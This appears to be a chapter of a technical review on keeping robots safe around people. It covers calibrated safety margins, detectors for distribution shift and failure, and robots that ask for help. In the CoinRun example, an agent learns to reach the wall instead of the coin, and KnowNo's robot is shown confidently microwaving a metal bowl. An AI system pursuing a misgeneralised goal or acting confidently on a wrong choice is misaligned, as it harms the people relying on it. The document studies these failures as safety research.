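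These results support the correction, but the test was favourable to the method. A single number, sideways speed, described the shift, and four of the five unseen environments lay between ones the model had seen. A new ward may differ in ways that sideways speed doesn't capture. For example, a patient who stops to rest has no sideways speed.

The size of the correction is also uncertain. One of the two successful versions estimated it from test data, which an engineer may not have for a new ward. The other used a formula that limits the root-mean-square difference between generated and real errors, but its correction requires a limit on the largest difference. A model could satisfy the root-mean-square limit and still miss a few very large errors.

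Computation time is another constraint. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and planning with 500 to 1,000 generated errors took less than half a second. In half a second, a robot and a walker approaching each other at a combined 2.4 metres per second would get 1.2 metres closer.

### Calibrating the safety value

A margin around a person's forecast position treats errors in every direction alike. But a 60-centimetre error is harmless if the person has moved away from the robot. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) therefore calibrates the error in a control barrier function's safety condition rather than the error in forecast position.

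That condition requires dh/dt + kh to be at least zero. Let B be the value of the left-hand side given what the person really does, less a small allowance for the time between control updates. Let B̂ be the value the robot calculates from its forecast. The filter permits an action only if B̂ is at least λ, the safety margin. The loss is the part of the error that the margin doesn't cover:

loss = max{0, |B − B̂| − λ}

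Conformal risk control chooses the smallest λ that keeps the expected loss below a limit, ε. This controls the size of the errors as well as how often they occur, but it doesn't yet give a probability of safety. For that, Gonzales and colleagues use Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative:

P(loss > slack) ≤ expected loss / slack

If the expected loss is at most 0.01 and the allowed failure probability is 0.05, the filter needs an extra slack of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The loss can't exceed 0.2 more than 5 per cent of the time, because its average would then be above 0.01. The filter now requires B̂ to be at least λ + 0.2.

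In the earlier example with h = d − 0.5 and k = 1 per second, this slack lowers the robot's permitted speed by 0.2 metres per second. At a gap of 3 metres, with a forecast walking speed of 1.1 metres per second and λ = 0.3, the robot may move at:

2.5 − 1.1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.9 metres per second

A failure probability of 0.01 would need a slack of 1, and the robot would have to slow to 0.1 metres per second. Markov's inequality requires this much slack because it must hold even for the worst possible distribution of losses. An engineer who only wanted to bound the failure probability could apply split conformal prediction directly to |B − B̂| and avoid the extra slack.

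The guarantee also covers only one time step, and only if the robot is in a safe state when the step begins. The experiments used 8-second encounters divided into 0.1-second steps. If failures were independent and happened in 5 per cent of steps, fewer than 2 per cent of encounters would be safe throughout.

### What the method assumes about errors

According to Gonzales and colleagues, the practical version of their method "does not rely on any distributional assumptions or worst-case bounds". It is true that the errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. But the proof assumes that |B − B̂| can never exceed some fixed number. Gonzales and colleagues reply that engineers don't need to know this number, because the calibration learns a suitable margin from data. Yet their rule for choosing λ includes the largest possible loss, M:

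(weighted sum of past losses + M) / (sum of weights + 1) ≤ ε

With M = 5, ε = 0.01 and a weight of 1 for every recording, the rule needs at least 499 recordings. The method gives older recordings less weight, which makes the rule harder to satisfy. If the newest recording has a weight of 0.99 and each earlier one has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the weights never add up to more than 99. The rule can then be satisfied only if M is below 1, however much data the engineers collect. They must either supply a value for M or leave it out of the rule, but the proof doesn't apply if they leave it out.

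The weights are necessary because each moment in an encounter depends on what the robot and the person did before, so the moments aren't exchangeable. The proof accounts for this with a shift penalty, ν, which raises the bound on expected loss from ε to ε + ν. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is hard to calculate, but expect it to be small if conditions change gradually.

Even a small penalty can matter. If engineers assume that ν is zero and use a slack of 0.2, but ν is actually 0.02, the bound on the failure probability rises from 5 to 15 per cent. The argument for a small penalty also doesn't apply to a move to another ward, because that change is sudden. The method makes weaker assumptions than one that assumes errors follow a bell curve, but it still assumes that errors are bounded and that conditions don't change too much.

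### Results in simulated crowds

Gonzales and colleagues tested the filter with a fixed λ and with a λ that a small neural network estimated at each step from the robot's and person's states, the distance between them, B̂ and the time. In the first test, a robot met one simulated person head-on, and the person passed on the left or right at random. In the second, the robot crossed a crowd simulated by a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians. The table also includes an ordinary barrier filter that ignores uncertainty about people and, for the crowd test, a planner that compares many sampled action sequences.

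| Test and method | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, ordinary filter | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| One person, fixed λ | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| One person, changing λ | 2% | 15% | 78% |
| Crowd, ordinary filter | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd, fixed λ | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd, changing λ | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |
| Crowd, sampling planner | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |

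The changing margin gave the best balance between safety and reaching the goal. With one person, a fixed λ was slightly safer but usually prevented the robot from reaching its goal in time. In the crowd, the changing λ led to fewer collisions than the fixed λ and let the robot reach its goal far more often. The crowd results come from 500 runs per method, but the one-person results come from only 100. With two collisions in 100 runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent.

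The violation rates are much higher than the collision rates because the robot was supposed to stay a full metre from people. Gonzales and colleagues aimed for 99 per cent safety and acknowledge that the robot didn't reach it. They attribute the shortfall to errors in the network that estimates λ. The theorem doesn't cover those errors. It is also unclear how much slack the robot had, because the paper lists a value of 0.99 in the experiments for the symbol that stands for the failure probability in the theorem. A failure probability of 0.99 would require a slack of only about 0.01, whereas 99 per cent safety would require a slack of 1.

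Gonzales and colleagues also expect both versions to perform worse under distribution shift, because the margins and the model of human behaviour come from data collected in advance. The pedestrian recordings contained no robots, so even a perfectly calibrated margin would reflect only how people walk around each other.

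## When the robot's own behaviour changes the data

A calibrated margin affects how closely and how fast the robot passes people, which affects how they walk. Engineers calculate the margin from errors in predicting how people walk, so changing the margin can make the calibration data out of date. Engineers can study a new ward before they move the robot there, but they can't observe how people respond to a new plan until the robot uses it.

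Suppose 95 per cent of walkers stay within 0.3 metres of their forecast positions when the corridor robot moves at 0.5 metres per second. When it moves at 1 metre per second, one in five steps aside and ends up 0.9 metres from the forecast position, so a 0.3-metre margin holds for at most 80 per cent of people. More recordings at 0.5 metres per second would not correct the margin, because they would only measure more precisely how people react to the slower robot.

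A similar feedback loop can arise without people if the robot's model of its own movement is wrong. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which the model reverses the direction of movement. The calibration runs are all safe because the original controller happens to move the system away from failure. Engineers then add the measured model error to a safety filter as a margin. Near the edge of the safe set, the filter pushes the system in the direction the model predicts is safe, which is actually towards failure, and a larger margin makes it push harder.

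### Changing the plan in certified steps

The 2025 method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limits how much the margin can change at once. It works in rounds, which they call episodes:

1. Engineers start with a margin wide enough to be safe.
2. The robot plans with this margin and carries out the same plan many times.
3. Engineers measure how far people were from their forecast positions and calculate the conformal quantile, q. This margin would have been enough for the plan the robot has just used.
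4. They calculate how much further people could deviate under a new plan and add this to q.
5. The robot replans with the new margin, and the next round begins.

Step 4 depends on two sensitivities. K_H is the most a person's path can shift per unit change in the robot's actions, and K_R is the most the robot's actions can change per metre of change in the margin. Their product, K, limits how far people's paths can shift per metre of change in the margin. For example, if a walker's path shifts by at most 1 metre for each 1 metre per second change in the robot's speed, and the planner changes that speed by at most 0.5 metres per second for each metre of change in the margin, then K is 0.5.

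The new margin, r, must cover the measured error and the possible shift:

r = q + K × |r − old margin|

The unknown r is on both sides because the size of the correction depends on the margin the engineers are trying to find. Suppose the old margin is 2.0 metres, the measured error is 0.8 metres and K is 0.5:

r = 0.8 + 0.5(2.0 − r), so r = 1.2 metres

If the measured error is again 0.8 metres, the next margin is about 0.93 metres, and the one after that about 0.84. Each round removes two thirds of the remaining excess, so the margin approaches 0.8.

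The correction matters when people react to the robot. Suppose they deviate more as the robot comes closer, and the required margin is 1.2 − 0.2r metres when the robot uses margin r. The table compares the method with simple recalibration, which uses each measured error as the next margin.

| Round | Margin with correction | Margin required | Margin without correction | Margin required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
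| 0 | 2.00 m | 0.80 m | 2.00 m | 0.80 m |
| 1 | 1.20 m | 0.96 m | 0.80 m | 1.04 m |
| 2 | 1.04 m | 0.99 m | 1.04 m | 0.99 m |
| 3 | 1.01 m | 1.00 m | 0.99 m | 1.00 m |

Both approaches end up with a margin near 1 metre. The margin is large enough in every round with the correction, but without it the margin is 24 centimetres too small in round 1 and slightly too small in round 3.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that each new plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α, with confidence 1 − δ in the calibration data. The proof requires that the sensitivity is correct and that at least one plan is permitted at the new margin. The confidence applies to each round separately, so with δ = 0.05 and 20 rounds, up to one round on average could rest on unrepresentative data.

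### Why the sensitivity must be below one

If people deviate more than the current margin allows, the robot has to widen it, but this also changes its plan, which may cause further deviations. With an old margin of 0.8 metres, a measured error of 1.0 metre and K = 0.5, the new margin is 1.2 metres. With K = 0.9, it is 2.8 metres. If K is 1 or more, no margin satisfies the formula, because each extra metre of margin could add at least another metre of error.

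If K is below 1, the next margin exists, but the proof that the margins settle requires K to be below one third because a widening step can overshoot. At K = 0.5, the proof allows such a step to leave the margin twice as far from its final value as it was before.

The margin settles more reliably when steps narrow it than when they widen it. If the robot started with too wide a margin and engineers could measure the errors exactly, every step would narrow the margin, and the same equations show that it would settle whenever K is below 1. With a limited number of runs, however, engineers can underestimate the errors in one round and have to widen the margin in the next.

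### How many encounters each round needs

To allow for an unrepresentative set of runs, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate the margin with a stricter miss rate than the one they want to guarantee. With n runs, it is:

α − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is zero or negative for up to 921 runs, so the robot can't calculate a margin. With 922 runs it is barely positive, and the margin is the largest error in the recordings. With 2,000 runs it is about 0.016, so the robot uses roughly the 98.4th percentile. If the corridor robot met 50 people a day, collecting the minimum of 922 encounters would take more than 18 days per round.

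Much of this cost comes from a loose inequality. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the approach to teams of robots and calculate the binomial probability exactly. Their condition is:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

It needs only 90 runs for the same α and δ, because 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. The robot would again have to use the largest recorded error, but it could start its second round after two days instead of nearly three weeks.

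Cherenson and Panagou also count each mission as one data point, however many robots take part, because robots in the same mission affect one another. The same reasoning applies to a group of five visitors in a corridor. If one stops and the other four walk into her, the robot has observed one unusual event rather than five independent errors.

### Results with a simulated pedestrian and drones

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car and a pedestrian who moved away more strongly as the car came closer, a reaction they deliberately left out of the predictor. With 1,000 runs per round and a target of 90 per cent, their margin shrank to about 0.78 metres, and both the predictions and the car's safety stayed at the target.

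Simple recalibration did much worse in the early rounds, when the pedestrian left the predicted region at some point in almost every run. The predictions recovered once the margin settled. A margin of about 0.54 metres, which the researchers calculated once and never updated, also failed almost every time. These failures were not necessarily collisions, because the pedestrian left the region by moving away from the car. The same prediction error would be more dangerous if someone in a corridor dodged into the robot's path.

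The other test had a simulated quadcopter flying among five others. Its margin started at 8 metres, and the researchers set K to 0.6. The first measured error was about 1.31 metres, which gives:

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres

By the fifth update the margin was about 1 metre. The quadcopter made much better progress towards its goal, and its predictions stayed above the 90 per cent target. The margin settled even though K was above one third, which is possible because the proof's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

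No collisions occurred with any of the four methods the researchers compared, so this test provides little evidence about whether the correction prevents them. The researchers explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions alongside robots that also avoided them, so changing one robot's margin had little effect on the others. The main benefit in this test was a smaller margin, which let the robot fly more directly.

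### Simulating reactions before the robot moves

A robot could also estimate people's reactions in a simulator, without first trying each plan on them. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this every time the robot plans. The robot first makes a plan with no margin for prediction error. It then simulates a crowd reacting to that plan, measures how wrong its predictor would have been, and replans with a margin based on that error. It can repeat this several times before it moves. A penalty for large changes between plans helps keep them from swinging back and forth.

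The guarantee begins only if the loop converges, which means that the final plan produces the same human behaviour as the previous one. It also requires a permitted plan. For N people and T future time steps, the probability that the robot keeps its distance from everyone is then at least:

1 − αNT

The main experiments used α = 0.05 with 10 people and 5 time steps, so this bound is −1.5 and guarantees nothing. A 95 per cent guarantee for the same crowd would require α = 0.001.

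The measured results were better than the bound. Over 100 simulated crowds, people stayed within the new method's predicted regions throughout the next 1.25 seconds 93 per cent of the time. This compares with 85 per cent for a fixed margin calibrated on crowds without a robot, and 89 and 91 per cent for two adaptive margins. All the methods exceeded the target for a single person, which was only 75 per cent. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 crowds with the new method and 99 with the fixed margin, so the better predictions did not measurably reduce collisions.

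The test also favoured the simulator, because Huang and colleagues used the same collision-avoidance rule to move the people in the robot's simulator and in the test crowds. One round of simulation worked about as well as three or ten, though they expect real people to require more rounds. But more rounds can't correct a simulator whose people react unrealistically. If simulated patients always step aside and real ones sometimes freeze, the loop will settle on a margin that suits the simulated patients.

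### Recalibrating until the data stop changing

Binny and Dixit collect data from the robot's actual encounters but don't calculate a correction for the next plan. Their robot starts with no margin for prediction error. After each round, it moves the margin most of the way towards the newly measured error, and it stops updating when the margin hardly changes. They prove that the data settle if the effect of the margin on behaviour, multiplied by the effect of behaviour on the margin, is below 1. The safety guarantee begins once the data have settled.

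The method was tested on simulated vehicles that reacted to one another. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used a margin, and the allowed miss rate was 15 per cent. In the three-vehicle test, all of them used margins, and the allowed rate was 10 per cent. Success meant reaching the goal in time without a collision.

| Test and method | Collisions | Missed predictions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
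| Two vehicles, no margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Two vehicles, calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Two vehicles, recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Two vehicles, recalibrated and predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, no margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Three vehicles, calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Three vehicles, recalibrated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Three vehicles, recalibrated and predictor retrained | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

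Calibrating once produced a margin that was far too wide with two vehicles and far too narrow with three. People's reactions can therefore make an old margin either unsafe or too cautious, and engineers can't assume which. Retraining the predictor in each round gave the best success rate in both tests.

The robot was much safer by the final round, but the early rounds needed to get there would be unacceptable with hospital patients. Two vehicles without a margin collided in 43 per cent of runs, and the method needs data from such runs to calculate its first margin. In the three-vehicle test with retraining, the first calibrated margin failed for 71 per cent of predictions, and 5.8 per cent of runs ended in a collision.

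In the three-vehicle test without retraining, the margins also began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past the stopping point. Perhaps the combined sensitivity was above 1, in which case the convergence proof would not apply. The practical stopping rule can't distinguish a stable margin from one that has only temporarily stopped changing.

The three methods require different evidence before their guarantees apply:

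| Method | Source of the first data | When the guarantee begins |
|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | A robot with a wide, safe margin | At the first plan, if the initial margin is safe and K is correct |
| Huang and colleagues | A simulator | When the loop converges, if simulated people react like real ones |
| Binny and Dixit | A robot with no margin | When the data stop changing between rounds |

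Starting with a wide margin suits a hospital best, because it doesn't require a period of unsafe operation. But it relies on a number that is hard to obtain.

Some methods avoid this number. *CoCoNav* (2026) adjusts its margins while the robot moves through a crowd, but it bounds only the long-run share of misses. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights its calibration data to account for the choice of a new policy. Reweighting generally gives more weight to old encounters that the new policy makes more likely. If the corridor robot has never driven faster than 0.5 metres per second, it has no encounters above that speed to reweight.

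### Who could know a person's sensitivity

K_H compares the path a person takes with the path the same person, with the same intentions, would have taken if the robot had acted differently. Nobody can observe both paths. A nurse who has walked past a slow robot can repeat the walk with a fast one, but by then she has seen the robot and may be in less of a hurry.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for K_H from limits on how strongly people react at each time step. The formula contains a sum that grows with the length of the encounter. If a small difference in a person's position stays the same size from step to step, the sum over 50 steps is 50. If it can grow by 10 per cent per step, the sum is about 1,164. The researchers acknowledge that the result can be too conservative even for fairly short encounters. In practice it could easily push K above 1, and the method would then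 be unable to widen its margin when necessary.

They suggest estimating the sensitivities from data instead, by trying several margins and finding the largest change in people's paths between any two of them. This is easy in a simulator, but in a hospital the robot would have to try smaller margins before anyone had shown they were safe. Engineers could vary the speed at random within the range they have already certified, then compare the errors at different speeds. The result would describe people in general rather than one person, which is enough to predict a percentile of the errors. But the next plan lies outside the tested range, so engineers would still have to assume people's sensitivity stays the same there.

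An estimate of K that is too low removes the protection. In the worked example, the engineers assumed K = 0.5 and reduced the margin from 2.0 metres to 1.2. If K is 0.8, the required margin could rise to 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.44 metres, and the robot would learn this only from encounters in which its margin was too small.

There may also be no finite constant K_H to estimate. The proof assumes that a small change in the robot's plan causes only a proportionally small change in where people go. But a walker choosing which side to pass on may switch sides because the robot is slightly faster. If an increase of 0.01 metres per second moves her path by 1 metre, K_H is at least 100.

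The robot's planner can make similar jumps. In a corridor 2 metres wide, a robot with a 2-metre margin can't pass anyone, so it waits. At some smaller margin, it suddenly starts to pass. Data collected while the robot waits are little help in predicting how people will react when it passes, and K_R is not finite at the point where the plan changes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also describe a slower calculation that doesn't need K_R because it compares the actual old and new plans. This would detect the jump and add a large correction, but the new margin might then be too wide for the robot to pass.

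If no new margin satisfies its conditions, Cherenson and Panagou's method goes back to the original conservative one. That is sensible, but in this corridor the robot would then wait whenever somebody came towards it.

### People who learn over weeks

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues model people as reacting to the robot during an encounter, but assume that the way people react stays the same from one round to the next. Their model would not fit hospital staff who learn over several weeks that the robot always gives way.

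Recalibration would eventually detect this change, but the correction would not cover it in advance. The correction is K times the change in the margin, so it is zero whenever the margin stays the same, even if the staff have learned a lot. Engineers could add a fixed allowance for learning to every round, but to set it they would need to know how much people's habits can change in the 18 days or more that one round may take. Shorter rounds would leave less time for learning, which makes the exact 90-run calculation more attractive.

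None of the experiments with these three methods involved real people. Huang and colleagues leave real-world tests to future work, as do Binny and Dixit. The simulated pedestrians and other vehicles followed programmed or learned rules, and the simulations did not include pedestrians who become bolder after weeks of meeting the same robot.

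## Noticing the unfamiliar and asking for help

Hospital staff who learn to cut in front of the robot can invalidate its guarantee without causing any fault. The margin still fits the old recordings, so the robot needs a separate check to detect the change, and a plan for what to do when the check raises an alarm.

A check can look for unusual inputs or for worse results. In the corridor, one can occur without the other:

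| | Robot still performs well | Robot performs worse |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs look familiar | An ordinary morning | A freshly polished floor lengthens the braking distance |
| Inputs look unusual | New paint on the walls | Parked gurneys leave little room to pass |

A detector that flags unusual inputs would raise a needless alarm about the paint and miss the polished floor. One that flags worse results could get all four cases right, but only after the robot had performed badly for a while.

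### Counting failures in a new place

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, test for worse results. They give each run a cost between 0 and 1, train a policy, and prove an upper bound, b, on its average cost in places like those in the training data:

b = average training cost + √( (D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / 2m )

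Here m is the number of training environments, and D measures how far training moved the policy from its starting point. The bound is wrong with probability at most δ. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the term under the root adds at least 0.033.

The robot then makes n runs in the new place. The detector raises an alarm if:

average new cost > b + √( ln(1/δ′) / 2n )

The last term allows for bad luck in a small number of runs. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′.

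Suppose the corridor robot has a proven bound of 10 per cent failed deliveries, with δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04. After 10 deliveries on a new ward, the allowance for bad luck is 0.40, so at least 6 must fail before the alarm sounds. After 100 deliveries, the allowance is 0.13, and 23 failures are enough. The formula is conservative because it holds for any cost between 0 and 1. If every delivery either succeeds or fails, an exact binomial test would need only 4 failures in 10.

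Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to grasp mugs, with a bound of 0.1, and then gave it bowls. Their detector detected the change after four grasps in simulation and three on the real arm. They also tested a simulated drone among obstacles in a new arrangement that was no harder than the old one. Two standard detectors, which use the output of the drone's neural network, raised an alarm in 98.6 and 100 per cent of tests, while the new detector did so in 0.1 per cent.

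On a real drone, the detector picked up wind from a fan at its highest setting. The drone's policy received only depth images, in which wind is invisible, so a check on the policy's output could not have found it. But the detector did not raise an alarm after ten flights through narrower gaps, which were designed to be harder. In simulation, the standard detectors picked up small harmful changes more often than this one did.

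The method can also declare a place familiar or answer "unknown". Farid and colleagues limit how often it wrongly declares a harder place familiar, but not how often it answers "unknown", so a robot that carries on as normal after that answer could miss many harmful changes. The false-alarm guarantee applies to one test on a batch of runs, so a robot that repeats the test after every delivery has more chances to raise a false alarm.

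The main drawback is that the robot has to incur costs before it can detect anything. Engineers can reduce this problem by counting close calls as costs. The drone's cost rose gradually as it came within a set distance of an obstacle, so it did not have to crash to register one. With a threshold of 1 metre, the corridor robot would record a cost of 0.3 for passing somebody at 70 centimetres, and a rise in the average cost could indicate that staff had begun to cut in.

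### Alarms while a task is under way

A count over many runs can't prevent a failure in progress, so several detectors from 2026 monitor vision-language-action models during each task. *SAFECAST* (2026) uses a probe, a small network that reads the policy's internal activity and estimates the risk of failure at each moment. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a simpler signal that needs no training. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements at a time, so consecutive plans overlap. If the plans disagree where they overlap, the task may be going wrong.

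Engineers must then decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this with a form of conformal prediction:

1. Record the failure scores in a set of successful runs and average them at each moment.
2. In a second set of successful runs, measure how far the scores depart from this average.
3. Set a threshold for each moment that would have stayed above the scores in nearly all of these runs.
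4. Raise an alarm the first time a new score reaches the threshold.

If new runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones, at most a fraction α of successful runs will trigger an alarm. Like the disagreement limit in latent filters, this threshold does not limit how many failures the detector misses. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* notes that engineers have no recordings of unseen tasks when they set the threshold. The guarantee on false alarms may therefore not hold when the robot starts a new kind of task, which is when the detector is most needed. *SAFECAST* tries to reduce this problem by changing the data used to train the probe and set the threshold.

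Even a fairly accurate detector can raise many false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and a detector catches 45 of them but also raises false alarms in 5 per cent of the other runs. It will raise about 48 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms will be false.

The warning also has to come early enough to act on. If the cup tips over after 7 seconds, an alarm after 8 is too late. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines detection time as the average time of the first alarm, counting only failed runs in which the monitor raised one. A monitor could score well on this measure by catching a few obvious failures early and missing the rest. The average also does not show whether there was still time to act.

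*RESCUE* (2026) evaluates an alarm together with the action it triggers. It restores the robot and its policy to an earlier state, tests whether an intervention from there can still rescue the task, and compares interventions by the cost of completing it. This measures an alarm's usefulness better than accuracy alone, although a hospital would have to count injuries separately from lost time.

### Which bowl?

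A robot can sometimes detect, before it acts, that it lacks the information it needs. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for robots that use a language model to plan from spoken or written instructions. In the paper's example, somebody tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. The metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

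In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is correct, and KnowNo uses the probability it gives each letter as the confidence in that option. KnowNo then uses conformal prediction to decide which options to keep. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot asks a person to choose.

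To set the threshold, engineers collect past instructions, label the correct option for each, and calculate one minus the model's confidence in that option. With 99 instructions and a miss rate of 0.15, the threshold is the 85th smallest result. If that is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2.

Suppose the model gives 0.46 to the plastic bowl, 0.38 to the metal bowl and less than 0.1 to every other option. Both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one to use. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the model might have given that option 0.91, and the robot would have gone ahead. But if the model gives the metal bowl 0.78 and the plastic bowl 0.15, only the metal bowl remains, and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. The guarantee allows the correct option to be missing in up to 15 per cent of cases, and some of those cases may be dangerous.

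For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrated on the lowest confidence that the model gave to a correct action at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task. They used 400 examples, which took about 4 hours to label for multi-step tasks. Because the calibration set may be unrepresentative, they calibrated with a stricter miss rate (about 0.11 for a target of 0.15, with δ = 0.01).

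The researchers tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted food by a person's preferences, with a target of 75 per cent, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent. "Simple set" in the table is a method that adds options until their combined confidence passes a limit. They adjusted this limit to match KnowNo's planning success.

| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Runs with a request for help |
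|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, simple set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simple set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking made a large difference, and KnowNo asked less often than the simple set for the same planning success. It still asked in most runs, partly because the researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76 per cent of its tasks, despite the 85 per cent target. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, so the robot can still fail while carrying out a correct plan, for example by dropping a bowl.

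The guarantee can also fail when the mix of instructions changes, as the corridor robot's margin did on the rehabilitation ward. For example, KnowNo might miss the correct option in 30 per cent of vague instructions and in no clear ones. Its overall miss rate would then rise from 15 to 27 per cent if the share of vague instructions rose from 50 to 90 per cent. The robot would not necessarily ask for help more often, because in some of these misses the model is highly confident in a wrong option.

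Robots that use newer language models may need to ask for help less often. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests of 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models trained for chat, the probabilities did not match how often the answers were right, and this did not improve in more capable models. However, answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right, and this link was stronger in more capable models. This suits KnowNo because conformal prediction can correct probabilities that are consistently too high, but it can keep questions few only if the model separates right answers from wrong ones. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, a weaker model, the system still met the target for planning, but the robot would have needed help in 86 per cent of cases instead of 67.

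### Caution in place of a complete reward

KnowNo has the robot ask about instructions, but a robot could also ask about anything else that training left undecided. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop and now finds a vase there. Like the oxygen tubes missing from an engineer's tests, the vase was missing from training, so the robot has no evidence about whether breaking it matters. Engineers could add vases to the training data, but they cannot add every object, and some objects don't exist yet. Plaut concludes that no reward fixed in advance can settle every case, so the robot should notice that the situation is unfamiliar, ask for help and act cautiously until help arrives.

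This is a strong argument against relying on a perfect reward, but caution can replace the reward only where the robot notices that something is unfamiliar. The robot that mistook a nurse's dislike of noise for a dislike of passing close to beds would drive over a noisy metal strip on a ward it knew well, and it wouldn't ask for help because nothing would seem unfamiliar.

Unfamiliar situations can also be difficult to notice. Plaut and his collaborators tested detectors in CoinRun, a video game where a character has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped past it and ran to the right-hand wall. It had learned to reach the wall, which during training had always meant reaching the coin too.

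The researchers let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of the level. Two elaborate methods for detecting unusual inputs, one of which compared several networks, did no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suggests that moving a small coin is a subtler change than researchers usually test such detectors on. Two simple rules worked best. Under the first, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability. Under the second, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to get help the longer it took. The second rule worked only because running to the wall did no harm. A robot heading confidently towards a patient may reach them before it asks for help.

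### Learning without irreversible mistakes

Most learning algorithms try different actions and see what happens, which is unacceptable when an action could kill someone. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) analyse a machine that can ask a mentor what to do instead of experimenting. They score each step by the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and multiply the scores to get the probability of avoiding it throughout. Even a robot that scores 0.999 at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

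Their first result is that, in general, a machine that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides situations into many small groups, so that the machine learns nothing about one group from an answer about another. The machine can't ask about every group, so it has to guess in many of them, and the small risks add up.

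The problem becomes solvable if the mentor follows a rule simple enough to learn from examples. The machine also has to be able to reuse advice in similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation:

|risk with the right advice − risk with advice from a similar situation| ≤ L × distance between the situations

If L is 0.02 and two situations are 0.1 apart, applying advice from one to the other adds at most 0.002 to the risk. The algorithm chooses an action with an ordinary learning method, then looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the algorithm asks the mentor. As the planned number of steps grows, the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero, and so does the total extra risk compared with the mentor.

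In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to machines that also have to do a task well. They compare the machine with a mentor who starts in the same place but makes their own choices from there. A robot that breaks its arm on the first day therefore doesn't count as successful just because it then does as well as anyone could with a broken arm. They prove that the machine can do nearly as well as the mentor and gradually stop asking for help.

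These results show that asking can make safe learning possible, but the number of questions could be enormous. The limit they prove for avoiding catastrophe grows in proportion to:

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

T is the number of steps, and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the upper limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n is 1, and about 534,000 if n is 10. A camera image has thousands of measurements. The real number of questions could be lower, but Plaut says the algorithm is not meant for practical use. It also needs to measure similarity perfectly, which he calls unrealistic.

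The proofs also rest on strong assumptions about the mentor, who must answer before the machine acts and always follow the same rule. The mentor may be imperfect, but then the machine is only guaranteed to be about as safe as the mentor. On a ward, three nurses might disagree about how close the robot may pass, and all of them may be too busy to answer. Ren and colleagues also make a strong assumption, that people answer the robot's questions correctly.

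If nobody can help, the machine can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a machine that can either follow its trained policy or abstain. The policy is known to work in familiar situations, and the machine explores slightly less familiar ones only while the possible loss is small. The paper proves that this can work if similar situations have similar outcomes and new situations keep coming from the same distribution. If every situation is far from anything familiar, there is no safe way to learn. The model also always gives abstaining a reward of zero, so it leaves out cases where doing nothing causes harm.

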